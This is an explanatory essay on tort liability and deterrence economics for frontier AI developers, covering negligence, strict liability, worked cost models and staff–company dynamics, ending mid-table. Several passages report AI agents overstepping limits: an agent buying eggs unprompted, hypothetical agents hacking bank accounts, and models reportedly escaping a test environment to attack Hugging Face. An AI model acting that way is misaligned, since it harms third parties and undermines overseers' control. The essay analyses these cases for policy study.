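# Tort liability as an incentive for AI companies to prevent mass harm

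## What is tort liability, and why is harm from AI an externality?

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one has wrongfully or dangerously caused to someone else. The injured person enforces this duty by suing in a civil court. It applies to drivers, doctors, builders and factory owners, and also to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A few of these companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are used in chatbots and software agents. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some researchers, and the heads of several of these companies, think that a future model could contribute to mass harm, meaning death, injury or damage so extensive that compensation could exceed even a large company's assets. Lawyers and economists have therefore begun to ask whether the prospect of lawsuits can make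 developers careful enough to prevent such harm.

The question is somewhat urgent because tort law applies without a new statute. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes American regulation of AI models in advance of harm as "anemic" and expects tort law to govern most of their risks until that changes.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

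The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes harm of a kind the law recognizes. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law. Judges built most of it case by case, although legislatures can and do change it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people with whom it has no agreement or prior dealings.

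An ordinary case shows the parts of a tort claim. On November 27, 1962, two contractors digging a tunnel for the City of New York set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. Ann Spano, who owned the garage, sued, saying the blast had wrecked it. Robert Davis also sued, saying the blast had damaged a car he had left there for repairs. The trial judge awarded Spano about $4,400 and Davis $329.

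Spano and Davis should have lost under the rule of negligence, which covers most accidents. A plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove four things. First, the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, in this case to take reasonable care not to damage neighboring property. Second, the defendant breached that duty, for instance by using far too large a charge. Third, the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognizes, such as a broken bone or a cracked wall. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses. Fourth, the breach caused the injury, which requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, usually meaning that the defendant could have foreseen the injury. Two higher courts took away Spano's and Davis's awards because they had offered no evidence of carelessness. New York had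 required proof of negligence in blasting cases since 1893, unless the blast threw rocks or other material onto the victim's land.

The state's highest court then abandoned the old rule. Chief Judge Fuld (1969), in *Spano v. Perini Corp*, wrote that the issue was "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage", not whether the contractors were allowed to blast. Fuld reasoned that blasting carries a substantial risk however careful the crew is, so the blaster should pay even without fault. Under this rule, called strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care.

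Under strict liability, the plaintiffs did not have to prove breach, but they still had to prove that the blasting caused the damage. The contractors' expert blamed the cracks on poor maintenance. A tenant testified that he had seen no damage before that day and had heard the explosion from three blocks away, and an insurance adjuster attributed the damage to the car to a shock wave. The case went back to the New York Appellate Division to decide causation, and in *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969) the court found that the blasting had caused the damage and upheld the awards. A victim of an AI system could find causation much harder to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank login a criminal steals with a model's help, and who may never learn that AI was involved.

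Courts reserve this kind of strict liability for a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. A separate body of rules, products liability, lets a person injured by a defective product recover damages from its commercial seller without proving negligence. The plaintiff must still show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. Lawyers often call products liability strict, though van der Merwe and colleagues consider it a mixture, with some parts close to negligence and much variation between states.

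A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to compensate for the loss. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a house owes the owner $3,000, and an injured person can also recover for pain and suffering. In exceptional cases, where the defendant behaved egregiously, a court may add punitive damages to punish and deter.

### Compensation and deterrence

Tort law compensates victims and discourages people from doing harm. The same payment often serves both aims, but compensation doesn't always deter. A taxpayer-financed fund could fully compensate every victim of a disaster and give the company that caused it no reason to be careful. Insurance raises a milder version of the problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to tort victims. Those payments compensate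 victims, but their effect on the injurer depends on whether careless policyholders pay higher premiums.

What makes a good liability rule depends on the aim it is meant to serve. American law caps the liability of nuclear plant operators, and the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that such a cap makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims, because it does little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Other scholars see tort law as chiefly a matter of justice between the person who did wrong and the person who suffered it. Ramakrishnan is sympathetic to that view but largely sets it aside for frontier AI, arguing that preventing something like a biological catastrophe plausibly matters far more than fairness between two parties. That seems right for mass harm, since many of the victims would not be alive to collect compensation. What follows therefore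 focuses mainly on deterrence.

Deterrence works through expected liability, which is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. If a developer faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion judgment, its expected liability is $10 million, and a safety measure that halves the chance is worth $5 million to it. This affects the company's decision even if nobody ever sues, as long as the company believes that somebody would sue and win if harm occurred.

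Economists distinguish two ways a company can respond to such a threat. It can change its level of care, which is how cautiously it does something, or its level of activity, which is how much it does. In Trout's example, a motorist's care is how cautiously they drive each mile, and their activity is how many miles they drive. The difference matters because courts in negligence cases look mostly at care. Weil points out that if a driver runs someone over in an SUV, the court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether they needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people on the road. For an AI developer, care includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse and guarding the model against theft. Activity is how many powerful models it trains and releases, including whether it should train or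 release a particular one at all.

### Costs that fall on strangers

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. The loss of Spano's garage was an externality of the Brooklyn tunnel, because he had no part in the agreement between the city and its contractors on the job and its price. If the courts had left him to bear the loss, the tunnel would have appeared to cost less than it did.

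Weil describes AI in the same terms in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. When a customer buys and uses OpenAI's product, the use may injure a third person. The price reflects the interests of the buyer and seller but not the harm to that person. If the responsible company has to pay for the harm, it must count that cost in its decision, and it has reason to hold back if the cost outweighs the gain. Ramakrishnan quotes an English judge who made much the same argument in an 1880 case about a dangerous machine. The judge said that if the owner's profit from such a machine cannot cover the damage it does, its use is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

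AI can also benefit outsiders, and Ramakrishnan thinks that advocates of strict liability for AI often neglect this. A model that is good at medical diagnosis may be worth far more to patients than its developer can charge. If the developer has to pay for every wrong diagnosis but earns only a fraction of the value of the right ones, it may decide not to offer diagnosis at all. Harm to strangers is still an externality, but so are these benefits, and a rule that makes developers pay for the harm without rewarding them for the benefits could overcorrect.

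Lawsuits also work better for some externalities than for others. They work for concentrated harm, such as a pedestrian hit by a car. The car's exhaust harms a very large number of people very slightly, and AXRP's guest prefers a gasoline tax to a lawsuit by each of them. People also couldn't easily sue over an AI system that spread political misinformation. The catastrophes discussed here would mostly involve deaths, injuries and property damage. Tort law handles these types of harm most readily, though not on such a large scale.

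Some of the harm that an AI product does falls on its customers, and is not external in this sense. Customers can partly protect themselves by refusing to buy, insisting on a lower price or writing protections into a contract. In the simplest economic models, Trout notes, buyers who understand a product's dangers pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has reason to make it safer even if no court intervenes. The argument weakens when buyers find it hard to tell how safe a product is, and few buyers of an AI model can judge this well. Still, a bank will pay extra for a model that is less likely to leak the bank's own data, but it has no such reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen, because it would benefit no more than everyone else. Trout concludes that liability is needed more where the victims are third parties, and compares their position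 to that of people living with a factory's pollution.

Some accidents harm both an AI developer's customers and third parties. For example, a firm might use an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a major technology platform. The firm has a contract with the agent's developer and can bargain over the risk, but the people who depend on the platform have no such contract.

### Three ways an AI model could cause mass harm

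*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) names cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and the loss of human control as the catastrophes that worry people most. For legal purposes, it helps to sort them by how the harm comes about, as van der Merwe and colleagues do with three hypothetical cases.

In the case of misuse, a company releases a model without carefully testing it for dangerous uses or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to write a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. The worm does millions of dollars of damage, and the criminal could not have made it without the model. A criminal could also use a model to make a weapon. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices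 create known biological threats. A company can also enable misuse without releasing a model, if it fails to secure the model and thieves copy it.

An AI agent can malfunction and cause harm without a criminal's involvement. For example, a user might tell a model to make money, and the model might hack into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in small ways. Ramakrishnan mentions an OpenAI agent that bought $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card without being told to. That loss fell on a customer, who could complain or cancel, whereas the owners of the hacked bank accounts might never have heard of the developer.

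In the third case, the harm starts inside the company, before any release. Researchers assessing a new model prompt it to write a worm, which escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Van der Merwe and colleagues published this as a thought experiment in 2024, and something close to it happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit vulnerable software, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). The models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited, though Booth adds that the same behavior inside a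 hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

Harm of this kind is the purest externality of the three, because without a sale no buyer can demand a safer product and no price can reflect the risk. Outsiders also know the least about this stage. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for anyone to check their claims or establish who is liable when something goes wrong.

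### What a disaster would cost the company itself

Even a developer with no prospect of being sued would have some reason to prevent a disaster, because it could lose customers, staff, investors and the goodwill of governments, and might not survive. But it would have less reason to take care than if it bore the whole harm. In the earlier example, suppose that the disaster would do $10 billion of damage to strangers and cost the company $1 billion in lost business. Halving a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster is worth $5 million to the strangers and $500,000 to the company. If the safety measure costs $2 million, a company that looks only at its own losses will not buy it.

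Reputation is an incomplete discipline in other ways too. Customers who are happy with a model may see little reason to leave when it hurts somebody else. Rivals would also bear part of the damage. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, to hurt the whole industry's reputation, and the company that causes it has no commercial reason to count its competitors' losses. In the extreme case, a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the company's owners and staff as well. Weil grants that this would be bad for them, but thinks they would not feel it as they would if all eight billion deaths were their own loss.

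A firm's wish to avoid bankruptcy can lead it to take more care or less. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, the firm may take more care than is best for society. If low profits are the greater danger, spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely, so the firm takes less care. Evans and Gilpatric had polluting firms in mind, and their result is theoretical. Studies of real companies find less safe products or more workplace injuries where profit margins are thin, but Trout notes that tight budgets alone could explain this.

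## How much precaution is socially optimal, and when does liability produce it?

A company that counts only its own losses takes too little care, but a developer can remove all risk only by building nothing, so the optimal level of care lies somewhere in between. The usual method for finding that level comes from the economic analysis of accident law, which legal scholars such as Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner began in the early 1970s and economists later put into mathematical form. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) surveys that work and sets out its basic model.

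### The lowest total cost

Let x be the amount a company spends on precaution, p(x) the chance of an accident once it has spent that much, and H the harm the accident would do, measured in money. Expected harm is then p(x)H. Society bears the cost of the precaution as well as the harm, so it does best when the company chooses the x that gives the smallest value of

x + p(x)H.

Suppose the company spends one more dollar. The first term rises by a dollar. The second term falls by −p′(x)H, where p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of an accident changes with spending (a negative number, since precaution makes accidents less likely). As long as expected harm falls by more than a dollar, the extra dollar is worth spending. The total is lowest where

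−p′(x)H = 1,

which means that the last dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. This amount, written x*, is socially optimal precaution. The condition assumes that early dollars prevent more than a dollar of harm each and that later ones achieve less and less. Economists call this an interior solution. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm, the best amount is zero.

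Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that would do 100 of harm. With no care, it has a 15 percent chance of happening. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10 percent, while high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8 percent. The cost of care plus the expected harm is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. Moderate care is best even though high care is safer, because going from moderate to high costs another 3 and prevents only 2 of expected harm.

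### How liability leads a company to the same answer

Under strict liability, the company pays H whenever its activity causes the accident. Its expected cost is its spending on precaution plus expected damages, or x + p(x)H. Society wants to minimize the same sum, so a company that minimizes its own costs chooses x*. Nobody outside the company has to calculate x*. Weil said on AXRP that the aim is to make a developer as cautious as it would be if it "owned the world" and stood to lose all of its value.

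As Shavell points out in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, a company whose liability equals the harm it does to strangers will also tend to charge more for a dangerous product, so customers will buy less of it.

Negligence can produce the same precaution as strict liability. The company pays for harm only if it spent less on precaution than the court's standard of care requires. If the court sets the standard at x*, the company has no reason to spend more, because x* already frees it from liability. If it spends less, it must pay for the harm, and its expected cost is again x + p(x)H. That sum is never lower than x* + p(x*)H, which is more than x* alone, so complying is cheaper. In Shavell's example, the company's expected cost is 15 with no care, 3 with moderate care and 6 with high care. It chooses moderate care, as it would under strict liability, but the victims bear the remaining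 expected harm of 10. Whether victims should bear that harm is part of the debate over which rule suits AI.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, expressed the standard of care as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), long before economists did. On January 4, 1944, men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of six barges to a pier in New York harbor. The row broke loose soon afterwards, and one barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

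The barge's owner wanted compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who doesn't take the precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that an accident was foreseeable because the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic, and that it was fair to require an attendant aboard during working hours. The court found the owner partly to blame and let it recover only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking.

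Hand's formula matches the economic model only if B and PL refer to one additional precaution at a time. Otherwise courts can require too much care. In Shavell's example, high care costs 6 in total and prevents 7 of expected harm compared with no care, so a court that compared those totals would call moderate care negligent. The court should instead compare the extra 3 that high care costs over moderate care with the extra 2 of expected harm that it prevents. For an AI developer, a court would ask what another month of testing would have cost and how much expected harm it would have prevented, given the testing the company had already done.

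Calabresi treated accident law as a way to keep the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them low. One way is to put the loss on the party who can avoid the accident at lower cost, whom economists call the least-cost avoider. Shavell notes that this works well only when either party could prevent the accident alone. Someone killed by an engineered virus could have done almost nothing to prevent it, so the developer whose model helped make the virus could clearly have avoided the harm at lower cost than the victim. A hospital hit by a cyberattack, however, might have prevented it by updating its software. If the developer fully compensates every such hospital, hospitals have less reason to update. Courts can address this by reducing the compensation of careless victims, as Hand's court did with the barge owner.

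### A worked example for AI

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety regimes. His developer has only $5 billion in assets, but it's easier to begin with one that could pay the whole $200 billion. His figures imply the following costs.

| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Total social cost |
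|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive regime is the most expensive, but it has the lowest total social cost. It costs $150 million more than the advanced regime and prevents $800 million more in expected harm. Under strict liability, the company's expected cost equals the total social cost, so the company would choose the comprehensive regime. Under negligence, a court that applied the Hand formula to these figures would require it.

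Even the comprehensive regime leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 billion disaster. Spending another $800 million to halve that chance would prevent only $100 million of expected harm, so on these figures it would be a waste. If the disaster would instead do $5 trillion of harm, the same $800 million would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, and the company should spend it.

### What happens when the company pays only part of the harm

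The company may expect to pay only a share s of the harm. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* gives two reasons why: victims may not sue, and the company may be unable to pay in full. If half of the victims could trace their losses to an AI model, and the company could afford to pay a fifth of their claims, s would be 10 percent.

The company now minimizes x + s·p(x)H and stops where the last dollar of precaution prevents 1/s dollars of expected harm. With s at 1 percent, it rejects any precaution that prevents less than $100 of expected harm per dollar. In the example above, its expected costs would be $40 million with no safety regime, $30 million with the basic one, $60 million with the advanced one and $202 million with the comprehensive one. It would choose the basic regime and accept ten times the socially optimal risk. The comprehensive regime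 becomes its cheapest option once it expects to pay about 19 percent of the harm, so it would not need to bear the whole $200 billion to choose well.

When precaution comes in a continuous range of amounts, the effect on risk depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. A common assumption is that each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the risk that remains, which gives

p(x) = p₀e^(−kx),

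where p₀ is the risk with no precaution and k measures how effective the spending is. The slope of this curve, −p′(x), is k·p(x). Society's condition therefore becomes k·p(x)H = 1, and the optimal risk is 1/(kH). The company's condition is s·k·p(x)H = 1, so it stops at a risk of 1/(skH). Dividing the second risk by the first gives 1/s. A company that expects to pay 10 percent of the harm tolerates ten times the optimal risk, and one that expects to pay 1 percent tolerates 100 times.

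This result assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 10 percent chance of paying $100,000 as equivalent to paying $10,000 for certain. A company that dislikes risk would take more care. The result also requires an interior solution, in which the company's best choice is to spend something on safety. Suppose the initial risk is 2 percent, the harm is $200 billion, and every $50 million of safety spending halves the risk. The socially optimal spending is about $290 million, which would leave a risk of 0.036 percent. If the company expects to pay 10 percent of the harm, it spends about $124 million and leaves a risk of 0.36 percent. If it expects to pay 1 percent, the formula gives a risk of 3.6 percent, which is above the initial 2 percent, so the company spends nothing and the risk stays at about 55 times the optimum.

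A safety budget is a poor guide to safety. In these figures, the company that expects to pay 10 percent spends over 40 percent of the ideal amount on safety but runs ten times the ideal risk.

The factor of 1/s depends on the assumption that risk falls exponentially with spending. If doubling the spending always halved the risk instead, a company that expected to pay 1 percent of the harm would tolerate ten times the optimal risk, not 100 times. If spending cannot remove part of the risk, the factor applies only to the rest. Nobody has measured the curve for frontier AI, so the result suggests only that a company that expects to pay a small share of the harm may tolerate far more than the optimal risk.

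The exponential curve also limits how much is worth spending on precaution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb on computer security to AI agents. Under fairly broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss without it. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive regime costs 5 percent of the initial expected harm. But the limit depends on steadily diminishing returns. A single measure that eliminated an expected loss of $4 billion would be worth buying for $3 billion, or 75 percent of the loss.

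### Putting lives and delay into the sum

Mass harm would consist largely of deaths, so estimating H requires putting a money value on lives. American government agencies use about $10 million for each "statistical life". The figure reflects what people will pay for a small improvement in their own safety, not the worth of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the $200 billion of harm in Ramakrishnan's example corresponds to 20,000 deaths.

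Courts tend to award less. Weil explained on AXRP that tort damages for a death largely leave out what life was worth to the person who died, which he would like to change. If courts awarded $5 million for a life worth $10 million, s would be 50 percent even if every victim's family sued and the company paid every judgment. On the exponential curve, the company would then tolerate twice the optimal risk.

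Adding up costs in this way also ignores who bears them. Shavell usually leaves distribution out of the model because taxes and benefits can correct it. That is reasonable when the loss is a damaged car, but no income transfer can make up for a death.

Precaution includes waiting as well as spending. If a developer postpones a release by six months, x includes the value of what its users would have done with the model during that time. If the model would have helped doctors save patients, x also includes the lives lost to the delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, recalls his earlier finding that society might rationally accept fairly large risks from AI if the technology also reduced ordinary mortality.

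A delay can cost the company more or less than it costs society. If a customer buys from a rival instead, the company loses the whole sale, but society loses only the difference in value between the two products. If customers wait, they and the company both lose something, but the company's accounts include only its own loss.

Waiting also prevents harm. Weil said that if a release carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would want the developer to wait perhaps six months for better safety tools. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion if the American value of $10 million per life applied to everyone. Waiting would be worthwhile if it removed the risk and cost less than $80 billion, even without counting future generations.

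Delay reduces risk only if people use the extra time to improve safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a scenario in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not offer them as estimates. At that pace, one more month would lower the chance of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points, because safety researchers would know more before each new advance. Delay increases the risk in versions of the model where this added knowledge doesn't offset the longer exposure to existing dangerous systems.

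### Disagreement about the risk

The best amount of precaution depends heavily on p, the number people disagree about most. Jones estimates how much society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. His baseline is a 1 percent chance over the next decade, half of which no amount of spending can remove. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Counting only people now alive, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which still leaves a 0.67 percent chance of extinction. The best amount falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to zero if it is 0.1 percent.

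Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying how well mitigation works. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in the third of simulations where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. People who think current safety research achieves little therefore have some reason to oppose large spending on it, even if they think the danger is considerable.

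Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at a risk of about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid existential catastrophe. This figure estimates the most that society should give up to remove the risk and, unlike Jones's, does not depend on how much a given amount of spending would reduce it.

Liability also provides too little incentive for precaution when a developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its algorithm will do to outsiders. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that in this case, charging the developer for the harm that actually occurs is not enough to make it act as society would wish. The developer correctly predicts what it would have to pay if harm occurred, but underestimates the probability of harm. In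 the exponential model, a company that believes the risk is a tenth of its true size behaves like one that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm. The two effects multiply, so a company that believes both will tolerate 100 times the optimal risk.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer is more optimistic than society, and they judge the outcome by society's beliefs. But sometimes the developer will know better, because it has tested the system and the public has not. Strict liability then works well, because the developer can act on what it knows without persuading anyone, and it pays if it is wrong. Strict liability works badly when the developer's confidence is wishful thinking. This is a particular worry with catastrophes, because the developer may never have experienced one that would correct its estimate.

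### The conditions behind the result

Trout lists the idealized assumptions under which economists prove that liability produces efficient care. Everyone is rational and perfectly informed, the courts work as intended, and nothing else distorts the market. For an AI developer, this means victims must be able to identify the company and prove their case, and the company must be able to pay in full. If either condition fails, s falls below 1.

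Under strict liability, a risk-neutral company faces the right incentive as long as damage awards are right on average, even if some are too high and others too low. Under negligence, a court must also know what precautions the company took, what further ones would have cost and how much they would have reduced the risk. If the court sets the standard too low, the company can meet it and take no further care. If the company can't tell what the court will decide, it may take more care than is optimal to avoid being wrongly found negligent. A judge or jury would have little past experience from which to estimate any of these quantities for a new kind of AI model.

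For liability to produce optimal precaution, the company must also bear the full burden of its precautions, including the benefits other people lose. Ramakrishnan's point about benefits to outsiders applies here. A developer that must pay for every cyberattack made with its model, but earns nothing when defenders use the model to repair software, may withhold the model even if the repairs would prevent more harm than the attacks cause.

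## Why can a company take more risk than its own staff would choose?

The economic model of precaution treats a company as a single decision-maker that adds up its costs and picks the cheapest option. Many people who work at frontier developers worry openly about catastrophe, which might lead their companies to take more care than the model predicts, even without the threat of a lawsuit. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, the AI researcher Vojta Kovarik (2025) argues that having responsible staff does not guarantee this extra care.

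### Bankruptcy and the end of the world

Kovarik starts with a company that cares only about money. Bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for it, because either would wipe out its owners' investment. The company has two options. Option A, which loosely represents racing ahead, carries a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and a 90 percent chance that nothing happens. Under Option B, which loosely represents slowing down, the company is certain to lose 20 percent of its market share. For simplicity, Kovarik assumes that Option A has no benefit and that everybody knows this.

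If the company's value is proportional to its market share, Option B costs it 20 percent of that value. Option A costs it 10 percent on average, because the company has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. A company that followed its financial interests would therefore choose Option A, even though the expected toll is 800 million deaths. It would make the same choice whenever the chance of destroying the world was below 20 percent.

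Kovarik calls the scenario unrealistic, and the owners and managers would die too, which gives them a personal reason to prefer Option B. But he claims that a company might take Option A even if all its employees preferred Option B.

### How a company can override its staff

The most familiar way for a company to get its staff to accept more risk is to pay them. A salary persuades people to work when they would rather stay at home, and a very large one, or the chance to shape the future, might persuade them to accept a gamble they dislike. But pay would not persuade everyone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who replied to Kovarik, guessed that many senior people there no longer work for the money. He thought a very capable person who cared mainly about money would leave after a few years to retire or found a startup.

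Selective hiring could let a company take more risk even if money doesn't sway its staff. In Kovarik's example, the true risk is 10 percent, but people's estimates vary. If the company hires only people who think the risk is acceptably low, its whole staff will sincerely and wrongly believe that Option A is fine. Suppose, for instance, that applicants' estimates are spread evenly between zero and 20 percent, and so are right on average. If only those who put the risk below 5 percent take the job, the average estimate inside the company is 2.5 percent, a quarter of the true figure. The company could also select for people too shy to object.

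Gao considered this mechanism "very real" at OpenAI, although much of the selection he described was by the workers themselves. Many people who fear extinction refuse to join, and many who do join become stressed and leave. A public example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and, according to Fortune (2026), accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Each such departure leaves the remaining staff slightly less worried on average, even if the company didn't intend this.

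A company can also keep people from learning enough to object. If recognizing the danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk to each other know one each, nobody knows enough to recognize it. Gao doubted that this explained much at OpenAI, which he thought seldom restricted information deliberately. He added that teams in a large company drift apart by default and that getting them to talk takes increasing effort.

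A company that needs its staff to go along with a dangerous release can also fire anyone who refuses. If only one employee refuses, a more compliant person takes the job and the release goes ahead. If the whole team refused, the release might stop, but no member can count on the others. Kovarik notes that even a lone refusal hinders the company, because it causes delay and the replacement is probably less skilled, so he still advises people not to go along with things they oppose.

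In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a letter, they said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

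The public facts do not establish which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish staff for mishandling confidential material, but it can also use such a rule against people it finds inconvenient. Colleagues who cannot tell which happened may become more cautious, so the dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Gao had written in 2025 that, apart from one complicated case, OpenAI did not really fire people for caring about extinction. He thought they far more often felt sidelined and left.

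Kovarik expects most of this to happen without anyone planning it, because companies whose habits help their profits tend to outlast the others. For example, Gao observed that OpenAI gives more resources to work that is obviously useful to the company, as any business must. Safety research therefore does much better there if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure in a model that the public already uses. Research on dangers that no customer has yet encountered is harder to justify.

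Kovarik presents his list of mechanisms as proof that a company can take more risk than its staff would choose. He is confident that these mechanisms play some role in real AI companies, but does not know how much each matters. He allows that a company's internal dynamics could even make it behave more responsibly overall.

### What the staff of AI companies want

The argument is most striking if nearly every employee objects to what the company does, which was probably not the case at OpenAI in 2025. Gao guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues did not take extinction from AI seriously, and that perhaps most did not really take human-level AI seriously. He compared them to Amazon employees, who mostly have no strong opinions about the future of delivery drones.

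Concern was much more visible by July 28, 2026, when employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them signed. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could become too fast for anyone to control the results. They said each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down.

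The statement is good evidence that many people inside these companies see a danger and feel that their employers cannot deal with it alone. It is weaker evidence of a split between staff and management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that both companies endorsed it. The signers also did not ask any company to slow down at the time. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause.

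The signers were also a small minority. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that put them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Those headcounts would include many people who do not build models, and Mowshowitz notes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. An employee who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement or feared the consequences. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list from the day of publication, when 267 of the 1,134 signers had withheld their names, perhaps because they feared their employer or disliked publicity.

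Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. This is closer to the disagreement Kovarik has in mind, but "many" could mean a majority or a vocal minority. The companies had not released these models, so they had not overruled the staff who worried about release. The employees who wanted training to stop still had a real disagreement with their employers, because a model can do harm before release.

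### What a company loses by slowing down alone

Competition can push a company towards risk even if its managers agree with its most worried employees. If it delays a model by six months, customers can buy from a rival, investors can move their money to a faster-growing company, and researchers who want to work on the best models can leave. Axios (2026), in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all slowed down.

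This example uses invented figures to show how this works and what liability could change. Two similar companies each decide whether to release a model early or wait for better safeguards. An early release imposes an expected $40 billion of harm on strangers. The table gives one company's expected profit.

| The company's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
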